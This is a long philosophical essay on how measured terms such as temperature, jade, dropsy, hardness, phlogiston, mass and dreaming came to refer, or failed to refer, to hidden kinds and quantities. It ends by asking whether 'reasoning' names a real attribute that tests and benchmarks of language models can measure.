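Teller points out in *Measurement Accuracy Realism* that "temperature is mean kinetic energy", which philosophers often treat as a discovery like "water is H2O", is a classical idealisation that ignores quantum mechanics. It fails badly for liquid helium. In quantum mechanics, closely packed atoms keep moving however cold they are. At 2 K, the atoms in liquid helium have about as much kinetic energy on average as the atoms of an ideal gas at 10 K. Thin helium gas at 5 K is hotter than this liquid, although its atoms have only about half as much kinetic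 energy on average. Kripke's remark that one body is hotter than another just when its molecules have more kinetic energy on average is therefore false, though it holds for most everyday objects.

### Counting arrangements

The general definition starts from what happens when two bodies touch. Let *W* be the number of ways in which the parts of a body could be arranged, given its total energy *E*. Its entropy is *S* = *k* ln *W*. If a little energy d*E* passes from body 2 to body 1, the total entropy changes by

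(d*S*₁/d*E*₁ − d*S*₂/d*E*₂) d*E*.

Large collections of particles almost always move towards the kind of state that can come about in the most ways. Energy therefore flows into whichever body has the larger d*S*/d*E*, and the flow stops when the two are equal. Since temperature is what becomes equal when things touch, physicists define it by

1/*T* = d*S*/d*E*,

with the volume and the number of particles held fixed. For an ideal gas of *N* atoms, *W* is proportional to *E* raised to the power 3*N*/2. Then d*S*/d*E* is 3*Nk*/2*E*, so *E*/*N* = (3/2)*kT*, and the earlier result turns out to be a special case.

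The definition also covers things that have no kinetic energy to speak of. Imagine *N* atomic magnets, or spins, fixed in a crystal, each of which has either no energy or an energy ε. If *n* of them are in the upper state, the total energy is *n*ε, and the number of arrangements is

*W* = *N*!/(*n*!(*N* − *n*)!).

With ten spins, going from two in the upper state to three raises *W* from 45 to 120. Adding energy creates more possible arrangements, as it does in a gas. But going from seven to eight lowers *W* from 120 to 45, because the spins are running out of room for more energy. Past the halfway point, entropy falls as energy rises, so d*S*/d*E* is negative, and so is the temperature. When *N* is large, the formula for *W* gives

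1/*T* = (*k*/ε) ln((*N* − *n*)/*n*).

The table shows the results if ε/*k* is 1 K.

| Share of spins in the upper state | 1/*T* (per kelvin) | *T* |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 0.46 K |
| 25% | 1.10 | 0.91 K |
| 50% | 0 | infinite |
| 75% | −1.10 | −0.91 K |
| 90% | −2.20 | −0.46 K |

Each row is hotter than the one above it, because energy flows towards the system with the larger 1/*T*. A system at −0.91 K gives energy to anything at a positive temperature, however high. With negative temperatures included, a higher *T* no longer always means a hotter system, but a lower 1/*T* still does. *Constraining the physics of the early Universe* (2019) treats the infinite value of *T* in the middle as a sign that 1/*T* is the physically meaningful quantity.

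Edward Purcell and Robert Pound first produced states with negative absolute temperature in 1951, using the spins of atomic nuclei, as *Some positive thoughts about negative absolute temperature* (2022) recounts. *Gibbs, Boltzmann, and negative temperatures* (2014) describes one way to do it, which is to reverse the sign of ε so that the two spin states swap energies. If most spins were in the lower state, most are now in the upper state, which physicists call an inverted population. The atoms that carry the spins can meanwhile vibrate as they would in any crystal at room temperature, so we cannot infer the temperature of the spins from the atoms' kinetic energy.

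Some physicists deny that a system can really have a negative temperature. *Negative Absolute Temperatures* (2019) argues that no reversible process leads to one, so the formula does not apply. Another objection defines entropy differently, by counting all the arrangements with energy *up to* a given limit. That count can only grow as the limit rises, so the resulting temperature is always positive. *Statistical Mechanics of Systems with Negative Temperature* (2021) reviews the dispute and finds that negative temperatures fit both the theory and numerical simulations.

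A serious drawback of the rival entropy is that it gives very different temperatures for a large and a small sample with the same share of inverted spins, although no energy would flow between them if they touched. If "temperature" means the quantity that becomes equal on contact, d*S*/d*E* is the better definition.

### What the word named

The discoveries about helium and spins leave two ways to describe what earlier speakers meant by "temperature". We could say that the word used to mean average kinetic energy, and that physicists changed its meaning when they adopted 1/*T* = d*S*/d*E*. Or we could say that it had always named the quantity that becomes equal in things that touch, and that physicists had overgeneralised from gases when they identified that quantity with average kinetic energy.

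The second description fits the history much better. A thermometer works by reaching the same temperature as whatever it touches, and people relied on this long before anyone connected temperature with the energy of molecules. Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, argues that temperature remained the same concept through two radical changes in theory, even though each brought new definitions. In a reply, *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, Norton (2011) explains that this is possible because a word can keep referring to the same quantity when people believe false things about that quantity, provided there is no similar quantity for the word to refer to instead.

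Early users of thermometers could have been referring to at least one quantity other than temperature, the amount of heat in a body. Sherry (2011) credits the Scottish chemist Joseph Black, working around 1760, with making it possible to distinguish instruments that measure how much hotter one thing is than another from those that show only that it is hotter. Black also distinguished heat from temperature, so the period before him is a weaker example of stable reference than the period after.

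Teller denies that a phrase like "the temperature of the water in this glass" ever has a fully settled reference. The water is slightly warmer in some places than in others, its temperature fluctuates, and the theories that define temperature are idealised. He therefore argues that nothing in the world makes 20.258743… °C the one correct value.

Teller is right that temperature has no exact value down to the last few decimals. But the fluctuations in a glass of water amount to about 30 trillionths of a degree, and even the differences between top and bottom are usually small. Neither comes close to accounting for the error in De Luc's water thermometer, which read 19.2 when it should have read about 40. Teller also accepts that we do no harm by talking as if there were an exact value.

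### Three explanations of the improvement

Realists about measurement say that temperature was there all along and that people became better at detecting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* sets out their main arguments. One is much like Russell's objection to Bridgman, and another is that realism explains why thermometers that work in quite different ways give similar readings. Realism does not explain how Regnault or anyone else could tell that they were getting closer to the true values, since they never had those values to compare with.

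In the process Chang calls epistemic iteration, people start with a standard they have no proof of, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. For example, a cave feels warmer in winter than in summer, but a thermoscope shows the opposite. People first trusted the thermoscope because it mostly agreed with their skin, and ended up trusting it over their skin. In the same way, once Regnault had chosen air as his standard, he could measure how unevenly mercury expands. The 1860 Encyclopaedia Britannica gives his figures for three equal steps of 180 °F as one part in 55.08, then one in 54.61, then one in 54.01.

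This is a convincing description of what happened, and a realist can accept nearly all of it. But Chang also says, in passages quoted in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac, 2019), that scientific progress "cannot mean closer approach to the truth", since nobody can compare a theory with reality directly. This conclusion does not follow from the history, because people could have been getting closer to the truth without being able to check.

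The philosopher Eran Tal asks how we know that two procedures measure the same quantity. If two instruments disagree, either one is inaccurate or they are measuring different things. Tal argues that no evidence can settle this by itself, because an undiscovered error could explain any disagreement. Jalloh (2024) explains in *Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement* that Tal thinks scientists have to assume a common quantity before they can look for errors. They then model what affects each instrument's readings and how uncertain those readings are. The assumption holds up if the corrected results agree within those uncertainties and the models fit what else is known.

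For example, Regnault's two mercury thermometers differed by 6.5 degrees at 350 °C. Modelling the expansion of each kind of glass removes most of the difference, so we say that both thermometers were measuring temperature and that the glass distorted the readings. Tal's account explains better than the other two how physicists decide such cases. It also explains why they do not treat every disagreement as the discovery of a new quantity.

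But if agreement between models were all that made quantities the same, the models could never all be wrong about it. Jalloh looks for an outside check in dimensional analysis, which tracks whether a quantity is a length, a mass, a length divided by a time, and so on. Two procedures whose results have different dimensions cannot be measuring the same quantity. This check would separate temperature from temperature divided by pressure, but it cannot show that two quantities are the same. Entropy and heat capacity, for example, are different quantities with the same dimensions, both measured in joules per kelvin.

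### What could decide between them

All three accounts lead us to expect that good thermometers will agree, so agreement alone does little to decide between them, and it can even mislead. In 1837 the French physicist Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with a thermocouple, which turns differences in temperature into an electric current, and got −40.5 °C. He had checked the thermocouple against an air thermometer. According to NYU, six alcohol thermometers then gave readings within half a degree of the same value. Chang calls this an impressive consistent ring of methods. The modern figure is −38.8 °C, so Pouillet's instruments agreed more closely with each other than with the value we now accept.

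Realists can describe this simply, by saying that the whole ring was inaccurate. Tal can say that the uncertainties were too small because the models were poor, but only by relying on later, better models. Realism more naturally explains what made the 1837 value wrong *in 1837*, before those models existed.

Isaac thinks the numbers provide a stronger argument. Someone whose classification runs into trouble can redraw its boundaries, but the distance between 360.5 and 354 is fixed before anyone takes a measurement. If nature were not stable at the point being measured, agreeing on definitions would not bring repeated readings closer together. He adds that procedures based on different theories often give the same value. Physicists have measured Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, using the jiggling of grains in water, charged oil drops and the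 blue of the sky. Their measurements were precise to two or three significant figures at first and to more than nine by 2014.

Isaac uses this to defend a modest realism. He holds that we can learn from measurement that there are fixed points in the world, such as the boiling point of water and the freezing point of oxygen, and how far apart they are, but not what temperature is. He also says that agreement between methods supports only what those methods did not already assume. All the measurements of Avogadro's constant assumed that matter consists of particles, so their agreement is not independent evidence that it does.

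Isaac's claim about distances is harder to accept. On the Kelvin scale, the gap between the freezing points of oxygen and water is 2.2 times the gap between the freezing and boiling points of water. On a scale like the one Thomson proposed in 1848, it is 5.2 times. Readings can be equally stable and precise on either scale, so we cannot use stability to decide which distances are real. The physicist Ernst Mach held that there is no fact about which liquid expands most evenly until people choose a standard, and he seems to have been partly right. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, objects that such choices were not mere conveniences, because scientists based the choice of air on experiments that tested how well results could be reproduced. That is true, but those experiments would have favoured air however Thomson had spaced his degrees. Isaac's argument works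 better for the order of the fixed points, which is the same on both scales.

The most useful evidence would come from methods nobody had adjusted to agree with older ones. If thermometers built on new principles agreed with existing ones at the first attempt, realists would have predicted it, while Chang and Tal would have to treat it as a welcome addition to a coherent system. Something close to this happened before 2019, when laboratories measured Boltzmann's constant to redefine the kelvin. Some measured the speed of sound in a gas and others measured electrical noise in a resistor, and their results agreed to within a few parts in a million. But the laboratories knew each other's earlier values, so a sceptic could suspect them of looking harder for errors when a result was out of line. They could remove most of that suspicion by hiding the values until each group had finished its corrections.

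## Measured terms that turned out to name several things or nothing

Temperature may be a misleading example, because the quantity people tried to single out with rough instruments turned out to exist. Putnam allowed that samples that look alike may belong to several kinds, or have nothing in common beyond their appearance. Different tests may respond to different properties, and a word for a supposed hidden cause may refer to nothing.

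### Two stones called jade

Putnam used jade as his example of one word that covers two kinds. In 1846 the French chemist Alexis Damour analysed a milky white piece from Asia and identified it as a form of tremolite, a silicate of calcium and magnesium, Ca₂Mg₅Si₈O₂₂(OH)₂. In 1863 he analysed a bright green jade that French soldiers had looted from the Summer Palace near Beijing, to find out whether it differed from the white stone in more than colour. It was a silicate of sodium and aluminium, NaAlSi₂O₆, so he proposed the name jadeite for it, and the white stone kept the name nephrite. Liu and Hughes (2025) quote both of Damour's papers in *Broken Bangle*, a history of the names for jade.

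Putnam was wrong to write that the Chinese do not recognise a difference between the two stones. According to Liu and Hughes, the Chinese understood that the green stone from Burma was a different material and called it *fei cui*, or kingfisher jade. They also have a broader word, *yù*, for any stone that is beautiful, tough enough to carve and able to take a polish, which includes both stones as well as agate, turquoise and lapis lazuli. Damour's discovery gave nobody a reason to correct that word, because it had never depended on what the stones were made of.

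Jade includes more than two kinds of mineral. *Fei cui* contains up to three closely related minerals, and some vivid green stones that gemologists had taken for pure jadeite are mixtures. Liu and Hughes describe one gem that tested as jadeite on top and as another mineral, omphacite, underneath. They accept that there is no exact point at which a stone stops being *fei cui*, and Chinese trade rules do not require laboratories to work out the full composition. "Jadeite" is much less precise as a name for the stones jewellers sell than as a name for a mineral.

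"Nephrite" comes from a Latin phrase meaning "kidney stone", which Europeans used for green stones from Central America because they believed the stones cured kidney disease. Those stones were chemically closer to *fei cui*. Damour gave the name to the white Asian stone because he mistakenly thought it was the same material. It is more sensible to say that the word now names the white stone than that mineralogists have been misusing it ever since, which would be true if reference simply followed the chain of use back to the first samples. Hacking uses the history of "jade" to illustrate Kripke's remark that a word can shift from one real thing to another.

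### Symptoms with and without a common cause

Putnam's contrast between diseases is more useful for thinking about tests, because doctors usually name a disease before they know its cause. In his example of tuberculosis, the patients turned out to share a cause. In 1882 the German doctor Robert Koch stained diseased tissue and found the same rod-shaped bacterium in wasted lungs and in the swollen neck glands called scrofula. He grew the bacterium outside the body and injected it into guinea pigs, which developed the disease. Doctors could then say that scrofula had always been tuberculosis, and that some patients with a cough and weight loss had never had tuberculosis.

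Putnam gave no example of a disease term that turned out to name several things, but dropsy is one. Doctors used the word for a build-up of fluid that made the legs and belly swell. In 1827 the London physician Richard Bright reported that some dropsical patients had urine that turned solid when he heated it, and that he found damaged kidneys when he examined these patients after death. Other patients had the same swelling but normal urine, and their hearts or livers were diseased. Doctors gradually came to regard the swelling as a sign of several diseases rather than a disease itself, and nobody concluded that only the kidney patients had really had dropsy.

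In 1975 Putnam said that doctors were still arguing about multiple sclerosis, in which the immune system damages the insulation around nerve fibres. The evidence now points strongly to a virus as the cause. *Epstein–Barr Virus and Multiple Sclerosis* (Bashiardes, Krashias and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of more than 10 million US military personnel over 20 years. Infection with the Epstein–Barr virus was associated with a roughly 32-fold rise in risk, and no other human virus showed a comparable association. A chemical marker of nerve damage rose in the blood only after infection, which makes it unlikely that the early stages of the disease led to the infection.

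More than 95% of adults carry Epstein-Barr virus and fewer than 1% develop MS, as Brownstein (2026) notes in *Uncovering how Epstein-Barr virus drives MS*. That alone does not distinguish MS from tuberculosis, since most people who carry the tuberculosis bacterium never fall ill either. The main uncertainty is what happens between infection and nerve damage. The review *Epstein–Barr Virus* favours the explanation that antibodies against a viral protein also attack a similar protein in the nervous system. A more cautious review, *Epstein–Barr Virus and Multiple Sclerosis*, leaves open the possibility that the virus plays different roles in different people.

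"Multiple sclerosis" has named one disease since the nineteenth century if the same immune reaction causes the damage in every patient. If the damage has several causes, the term is more like "dropsy." A pathologist could reply, though, that the damage is a shared hidden structure whatever caused it. Putnam's contrast leaves open how far back in the chain of causes we have to look.

### Hardness

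Doctors could eventually open the body and look, but people studying a property like hardness have mostly had to compare one test with another. Engineers and mineralogists use three main types of hardness test.

- In a scratch test, someone draws one material across another to see which leaves a groove. The result depends on how well the surface resists cutting and tearing. Friedrich Mohs used ten minerals to make a scale of this kind in 1812, from talc at 1 to diamond at 10.
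- In an indentation test, a machine presses a hard point into the surface. The Vickers test uses a diamond pyramid and divides the force by the area of the dent it leaves. For metals, the result mainly reflects how much stress the material can take before it deforms permanently.
- In a rebound test, a small hammer strikes the surface and bounces off. The Leeb test gives the speed of the rebound as so many thousandths of the speed of impact. The hammer loses energy in making a permanent dent, but the result also depends on how stiff and springy the material is.

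Indentation tests, in which a machine presses a diamond into the mineral, rank Mohs's minerals in the same order as scratching does but space them very differently. On the Knoop scale, another indentation scale, quartz is about 800, corundum about 2,100 and diamond at least 7,000. The step from corundum (9 on Mohs's scale) to diamond (10) is therefore larger than all the others put together. Thermometers can likewise order temperatures correctly but space them differently, and this kind of disagreement gives us no reason to think that there are two quantities.

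Rubber is a worse problem. The table compares mild steel with a soft, springy natural rubber. The figures for rubber are rough calculations based on its usual stiffness and the share of energy it returns after a blow, about 70%.

| Test | Mild steel | Soft natural rubber | Which is harder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch one with the other | Cuts rubber | Leaves no groove in steel | Steel |
| Pressure needed to push in a diamond pyramid | About 1,200 megapascals | About 0.5 megapascals | Steel |
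| Dent that remains afterwards | Clear | Almost none | Rubber |
| Leeb rebound number | About 400 | About 840 | Rubber |

The two middle rows come from the same push of the same diamond. The diamond sinks far deeper into rubber than into steel, but the rubber springs back when the diamond lifts. So even "indentation hardness" could mean either resistance to sinking under load or resistance to a lasting dent, and these rank rubber and steel in opposite orders.

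The rebound test works well on steels because all ordinary steels are about equally stiff, so a steel that dents less also makes the hammer rebound faster. Aluminium is only about a third as stiff, so an aluminium alloy with the same Vickers number as a steel gives a higher rebound. Makers of rebound testers therefore supply separate conversion tables for steel, aluminium and brass. Two properties can be mistaken for one when one of them stays constant in every case tested, as when a thermoscope is used only while the air pressure is steady.

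A metalworker could reasonably define hardness as resistance to permanent deformation and conclude that a rebound test measures it badly on rubber, but a manufacturer of tyres or rubber seals has no reason to accept that definition. Engineers have mostly avoided the argument by stating the test along with the number, as in "125 HV" for a Vickers result. Bridgman's advice to give different procedures different names works rather well here.

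### Phlogiston

Unlike "hardness," which has too many candidates for what it names, "phlogiston" has none that fits. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things gave off phlogiston, and that a metal heated in air did the same as it crumbled into a powder called a calx. They recovered the metal by heating the calx with charcoal, which they thought was full of phlogiston and could replace what the metal had lost. The theory was good in some ways, because it treated burning and rusting as the same process, which they more or less are.

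Phlogiston theory had trouble explaining why the calx weighed more than the metal. Antoine Lavoisier heated mercury for twelve days in contact with 50 cubic inches of trapped air. Red specks formed on the metal, and 7 or 8 cubic inches of the air disappeared. He collected 45 grains of the red powder and heated it more strongly, which produced 41.5 grains of mercury and 7 or 8 cubic inches of a gas in which a candle burned brilliantly. The mercury had taken up something from the air and released it again, returning to metal without any charcoal to supply phlogiston.

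Defenders of phlogiston tried to find something else for the word to name. Richard Kirwan thought it was hydrogen, and in 1871, long after most chemists had given it up, William Odling argued that "phlogiston" had meant something like chemical energy. Each suggestion keeps only part of what chemists had said. They had said that metals contain phlogiston and can gain it from charcoal, but mercury contains no hydrogen, and energy is not a substance that could be an ingredient of a metal. If we allow that much correction, we can find something for almost any failed term to refer to.

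Philip Kitcher offered a subtler solution in *Theories, Theorists and Theoretical Change* (1978). He argued that we should ask what a scientist referred to on a particular occasion, because the same expression can be linked to the world in several ways. Like Hao, he held that Priestley's "dephlogisticated air" referred to oxygen in reports about the gas he had collected, such as his remark that his chest felt light after he breathed it. But when Priestley used the expression to mean air with its phlogiston removed, he referred to nothing. Kitcher could therefore explain how Priestley made true and useful reports in the language of a false theory.

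This account seems right about the laboratory reports, though it has the modest drawback that Priestley's expression could switch between referring to oxygen and referring to nothing from one sentence to the next without his noticing. It is also hard to apply when he referred to the gas in the jar and invoked phlogiston at once, for example by saying that the gas made a candle burn brightly *because* it lacked phlogiston. And it doesn't give "phlogiston" itself a referent, since he never had a jar of phlogiston.

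### Newton's mass

In *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973), Hartry Field argued that Newton's word "mass" was in a different position, because two quantities fit it equally well. One is rest mass, *m*₀, which is what an observer moving along with a body would measure. The other is relativistic mass,

*m* = *m*₀/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *v* is the body's speed and *c* is the speed of light. At 60% of the speed of light, the relativistic mass is 1.25 times the rest mass.

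Newton believed that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and that its mass is the same for every observer. According to relativity, no quantity fits both beliefs. Relativistic mass times velocity equals momentum, but relativistic mass differs between observers. Rest mass is the same for every observer, but multiplying it by velocity gives too small a momentum. Field concluded that there is no fact about which of the two Newton's word "mass" named, and said that it partially denoted both.

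Despite this, Field thought Newton's physics was meaningful. On his account, a sentence is true if it is true whichever quantity we substitute, and false if it is false either way. "The Earth has more mass than the Moon" is therefore true. "A body's mass does not depend on its speed" is true of rest mass and false of relativistic mass, so it has no settled truth value.

Newton could not have observed anything that would have made him choose between rest mass and relativistic mass. The comet of 1680, whose orbit he worked out, passed the Sun at over 500 kilometres per second, and even at that speed the two masses differ by less than two parts in a million. The question became practical only after 1901, when Walter Kaufmann measured very fast electrons from radium and found that they were harder to deflect than they would be if their mass were constant.

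John Earman and Arthur Fine replied in 1977 that Newton had been talking about rest mass. Modern usage supports them, since most physicists now say "mass" for rest mass and regard relativistic mass as another way of describing energy. But physicists chose this usage later, and they might have chosen otherwise. The owner of the thermoscope already checked it against things like butter, a habit that pointed to temperature. Newton's habits fitted both masses equally well, so Field's verdict is more convincing for mass than it would be for the thermoscope.

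### What is in a glass of water

Even water is less simple than the slogan "water is H₂O" suggests. In pure water at room temperature, about one molecule in 550 million has split into electrically charged fragments called ions. Water molecules also link up briefly and trade hydrogen atoms. In a footnote that Hacking quotes, Putnam pointed out that real water always contains H₄O₂ and H₆O₃, and asked whether a bowl of pure H₄O₂ would be a bowl of water.

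The whole mixture of molecules and ions explains water's behaviour. McDowell cites the philosopher Erik Curiel, who describes water as a "mixed ionic bath" and notes that physicists can calculate its viscosity, electrical resistance and many other properties from that description. A single H₂O molecule has no viscosity, and a liquid made only of intact molecules would conduct electricity even more poorly than pure water does.

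Isotopes make it harder to say what counts as water. About one hydrogen atom in 6,400 in seawater is deuterium, which is twice as heavy as ordinary hydrogen. Water made entirely with deuterium, called heavy water, freezes at 3.8 °C and is about 11% denser than ordinary water, and animals die if it replaces too much of the water in their bodies. Chemists usually say that heavy water is water, but someone filling a fish tank has good reason to say that it isn't. Putnam said of a similar case, iron made of a single isotope, that the answer may depend on our interests.

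Thomas Kuhn, the historian of scientific revolutions, objected more generally that being H₂O cannot be enough to make something water, because ice and steam are also H₂O. Water must also be liquid. If we need two properties, Kuhn asked, why not three or four? We would then be back to listing properties, which the causal theory was supposed to make unnecessary. Kuukkanen (2010), in *Kuhn on Essentialism and the Causal Theory of Reference*, defends Kuhn's argument and sets out the replies. Alexander Bird answers that Putnam needs only the claim that water *consists of* H₂O, not that the two are identical. Mark Johnston similarly argues that a thing can consist of a material without being identical to it.

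This reply preserves half of Putnam's position. Kuhn agreed that a liquid has to be H₂O to be water, which is enough to show that a test is wrong when it passes a liquid of some other composition. He denied that chemistry alone determines which samples of H₂O count as water. He was right, and Putnam had partly conceded the point by asking for the same *liquid*. None of these complications makes water like jade, though, because nearly all the water that people meet contains the same ions and almost the same proportions of isotopes, so there is no second kind of water that the name could refer to.

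### When nothing is hidden

Putnam held that when the samples share no important hidden structure, or have so many hidden structures that structure stops mattering, anything with enough of the surface features belongs to the kind. When there are only two structures, as with jade, he thought people would say that there are two kinds of the thing. He would have said the same about water if H₂O and XYZ, the liquid on Twin Earth, had both been common here.

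Under this rule, a test that checks surface features is much harder to fault, but it can still go wrong by checking too few of them. A doctor who diagnosed dropsy from swollen ankles alone could be mistaken, even though "dropsy" did not name a single disease.

It is not always clear when Putnam's rule applies. Kuukkanen reports Kuhn's example of "planet". Ancient astronomers used the word for the lights that wander among the fixed stars, so they counted the Sun and Moon as planets but not the Earth. Copernicus reversed this. One could say that the wanderers had no common nature, so surface features decided what the word named, and the ancients were right to call the Sun a planet. But five of their seven planets orbit the Sun, so one could also say that the word had always named bodies of that sort, and that the Sun and Moon were in the sample by mistake, like fool's gold in a heap of gold.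 Kuhn thought that the word applied to a different collection after Copernicus. Putnam's rule cannot settle this without specifying how many exceptions a sample may contain.

The rule also does not give "phlogiston" a referent. Chemists used the word for a substance inside flammable materials that was supposed to explain burning, not for the materials themselves. A word for the samples can still refer to a class of things by how they look and behave, but a word for their hidden cause refers to nothing if there is no such cause.

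The table sets out the main outcomes.

| Outcome | Sign | What happens to the word |
|---|---|---|
| One kind or quantity (tuberculosis, temperature) | One cause explains most of the features, including some that nobody used in the original test | People keep the word and correct the old tests |
| Several kinds (jade) | Analysis divides the samples into groups with different make-ups | The word stays in general use, and specialists add a name for each kind |
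| Symptoms with no common cause (dropsy) | Patients with the same symptoms have different underlying damage | The word becomes the name of a symptom or goes out of use |
| Tests that agree only in part (hardness) | Results match within one class of materials but not outside it | People keep the word and state which test they used |
| Nothing (phlogiston) | Experiments contradict the central claim about the supposed cause, and no substitute fits | Scientists drop the word, but can restate some of the old reports in new terms |
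| Two quantities (Newton's mass) | Each quantity satisfies some of the central beliefs, and none satisfies them all | Scientists reserve the word for one quantity and rename or drop the other |

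## Whether "reasoning" could name a hidden property

Most of the words discussed so far stand for stones, liquids, diseases and physical quantities. "Reasoning" stands for something people do in their heads, and some philosophers deny that words of this sort refer to anything hidden. Philosophers had much the same dispute about dreaming in the 1950s and 1960s, after physiologists found what looked like a way to tell from the outside whether a sleeper was dreaming.

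### Dreams and eye movements

In 1953, Eugene Aserinsky and Nathaniel Kleitman reported that sleepers' eyes sometimes move rapidly beneath the lids. They woke ten people at various points in the night. People described a dream in detail after 75% of the awakenings during these rapid eye movements (REM), compared with 9% of the other awakenings. In 1957, William Dement and Kleitman got figures of 80% and 7%, and concluded that recording eye movements was an objective method for studying dreams. Montangero (2018), in *Dreaming and REM sleep, history and current conceptions*, points out that nearly all the 1957 data came from five sleepers.

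In *Dreaming* (1959), the American philosopher Norman Malcolm held that whether someone tells a dream when he wakes settles whether he has dreamt. Malcolm argued that we could not have learned the word by noticing a process inside ourselves, since nothing would show that the process was the same each time, or the same in other people. We learned it from hearing people tell their dreams. He did not think that a dream *is* the telling, any more than a sore foot is a limp. But he thought that psychologists who use eye movements to identify dreams have changed the concept, so that what they discover does "not pertain to dreaming" (quoted in Dearden's London thesis, also called *Dreaming*). Bridgman had similarly said that a surveyor changes the concept of length when he swaps his rod for a theodolite.

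Putnam replied to Malcolm in 1962 with the example of multiple sclerosis, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Dreaming* explains. If neurologists learned that a virus causes the disease, their concept of it would change, so on Malcolm's account they would now be talking about a different disease. Putnam thought it obvious that they would have learned more about the same disease.

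Dearden adds that psychologists had a reason for choosing eye movements. They first found that eye movements predicted who would report a dream, and only later treated them as independent evidence of dreaming. He also doubts Malcolm's assumption that every concept has a criterion that settles whether it applies. If we needed a criterion to recognise a dog, we would need a second one to recognise that the first was satisfied, and so on without end. In practice, people recognise dogs without being able to say what settles whether something is a dog.

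For a while, some researchers used "dreaming" as another name for REM sleep. Dement called a 1960 paper on depriving people of REM sleep "The effect of dream deprivation". Some professors told their students that infants dream for 15 hours a day, because infants spend about that long in a sleep that resembles REM. If the word had really come to mean REM sleep, nobody could have found out that the professors were wrong.

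But other laboratories kept waking people outside REM. One group got dream reports from 34% of these awakenings in 1959, and David Foulkes got 54% in 1962. In studies from 1979 to the end of the century, the average was 67%. Foulkes wanted to find out when a dream begins, so he woke people earlier and earlier before their next spell of REM was due, but he never reached a point at which the dreams stopped. Defenders of the eye-movement test said that people who reported dreams outside REM were remembering dreams from their last spell of REM.

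Part of the increase comes from researchers defining "dream" more broadly. Dement and Kleitman left out reports that were not coherent or detailed enough, whereas *A dream EEG and mentation database* uses the word for any conscious experience during sleep. This can't explain the whole increase, since Foulkes had thrown out about a quarter of his reports for being too much like ordinary thinking.

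This history fits Putnam's account in one respect. Researchers treated eye movements as a test of something they could already talk about, and they stopped treating the test as a sure sign of dreaming when they found it missed many cases. It also fits Malcolm's account, because they found those cases by waking people up and asking them, and so trusted the old criterion over the new one. With gold, chemists eventually trusted their tests over colour and weight, but nobody has yet found a brain state that could be trusted over what people say about their dreams. According to *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!*, researchers have not agreed on which brain activity goes with dreaming. In *The Dream Catcher experiment*, Wong, Noreika and colleagues (2020) looked for markers of dreaming in the strength of brain waves at different frequencies and found none. Their analysts did not know which sleepers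 had reported dreams.

Malcolm had the most trouble with sleepers who cannot talk. He said we are not being quite serious when we see a dog twitch in its sleep and say that it is dreaming. Language models present the opposite difficulty, because they give a fluent account of their reasoning no matter what produced the answer. Malcolm trusted waking reports because people learned the word "dream" from them. People learned the word "reasoning" partly from hearing each other give reasons, so his argument gives a model's account no special authority unless the model is relevantly like the people we learned the word from.

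### Growing and hunting

Putnam thought that verbs could name kinds too, and gave "grow" as an example. He imagined a machine that looks like a lemon tree and produces machine lemons that get bigger. He denied that these lemons really grow, because "grow" names the sort of process that goes on in ordinary plants and animals. He put "hunter" at the other extreme, among words with a single criterion. A hunter is one who hunts, and no discovery about the insides of people who hunt could show that they were not hunters.

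Putnam thought that few words stay as simple as "hunter". "Pediatrician" seems to mean a doctor who treats children, yet he could imagine us discovering that pediatricians are Martian spies. If all pencils turned out to be living organisms, we could say either that pencils are alive or that there are no pencils.

"Reasoner" works like "hunter", but this moves the question to the verb "reason", and "hunt" is not much like "grow". A hawk, a spider and a man with a rifle hunt by completely different means, and their common feature is that they are trying to catch something. "Grow" is also less tidy than Putnam supposed. Salt crystals grow by adding layers to the outside, and nobody thinks they only appear to grow.

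Whether someone reasoned depends on how they arrived at their answer, not on whether it is right. A student who has learned a proof by heart can write it out without reasoning, and a juror who weighs the evidence carefully can still reach the wrong verdict. But the relevant fact about how the juror reached her verdict might be quite plain, such as whether she would have voted differently if the evidence had been different. We could know that without knowing what happened in her brain.

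### A real attribute behind the scores

The psychologist Denny Borsboom has defended the view closest to Putnam's. In *The concept of validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this approach, a tester should first ask whether "reasoning" refers to anything and whether what it refers to affects the scores. A good definition can come later, as it did for temperature.

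The case for this view rests partly on how badly the alternatives do. In classical test theory, the traditional statistics of testing, a person's score is

*X* = *T* + *e*,

where *e* is random error and the "true score" *T* is the average the person would get over endless imaginary repetitions of the test. Suppose we say that reasoning ability is *T*. Then every test measures it perfectly, because *T* comes from the test itself, and a different test gives us a different ability. Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, in *Validity and Truth*, call this "the price of operationalism". Nor does it help to say that a test measures whatever it correlates with. Scores on a reasoning test also go up with vocabulary and years of schooling, so the test would measure those as well, and nearly every test would measure nearly everything to some extent.

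*Validity and Truth* nevertheless concluded that "Do IQ scores really measure intelligence?" is not a purely factual question, because the answer depends on which theory of measurement we choose, and no evidence compels us to choose a particular one. Borsboom soon withdrew this conclusion in his doctoral dissertation. If a test is valid only when a real attribute causes its scores, then the question is factual, even if nobody can answer it yet.

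A puzzle for children comes close to meeting this standard. The psychologist Robert Siegler showed children a balance beam with weights on numbered pegs and asked which side would go down. Young children tend to compare only the number of weights, while some older ones multiply weight by distance. If there are four weights on the second peg on the left and two on the third peg on the right, the products are 8 and 6, so the left side goes down, and a child who only counts weights gets this right. If there are three weights on the second peg on the left and two on the fourth peg on the right, the products are 6 and 8, so the right side goes down, and the same child gets it wrong. With enough items of both sorts, a tester can work out which rule a child is using.

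In this case, the answers have a real cause, and we can say how it produces them. The cause is a rule that a child either uses or doesn't, not a quantity that comes in degrees, and a total score out of 20 would hide it. So even if something definite explains how models do on a reasoning benchmark, a single number may not be able to measure it.

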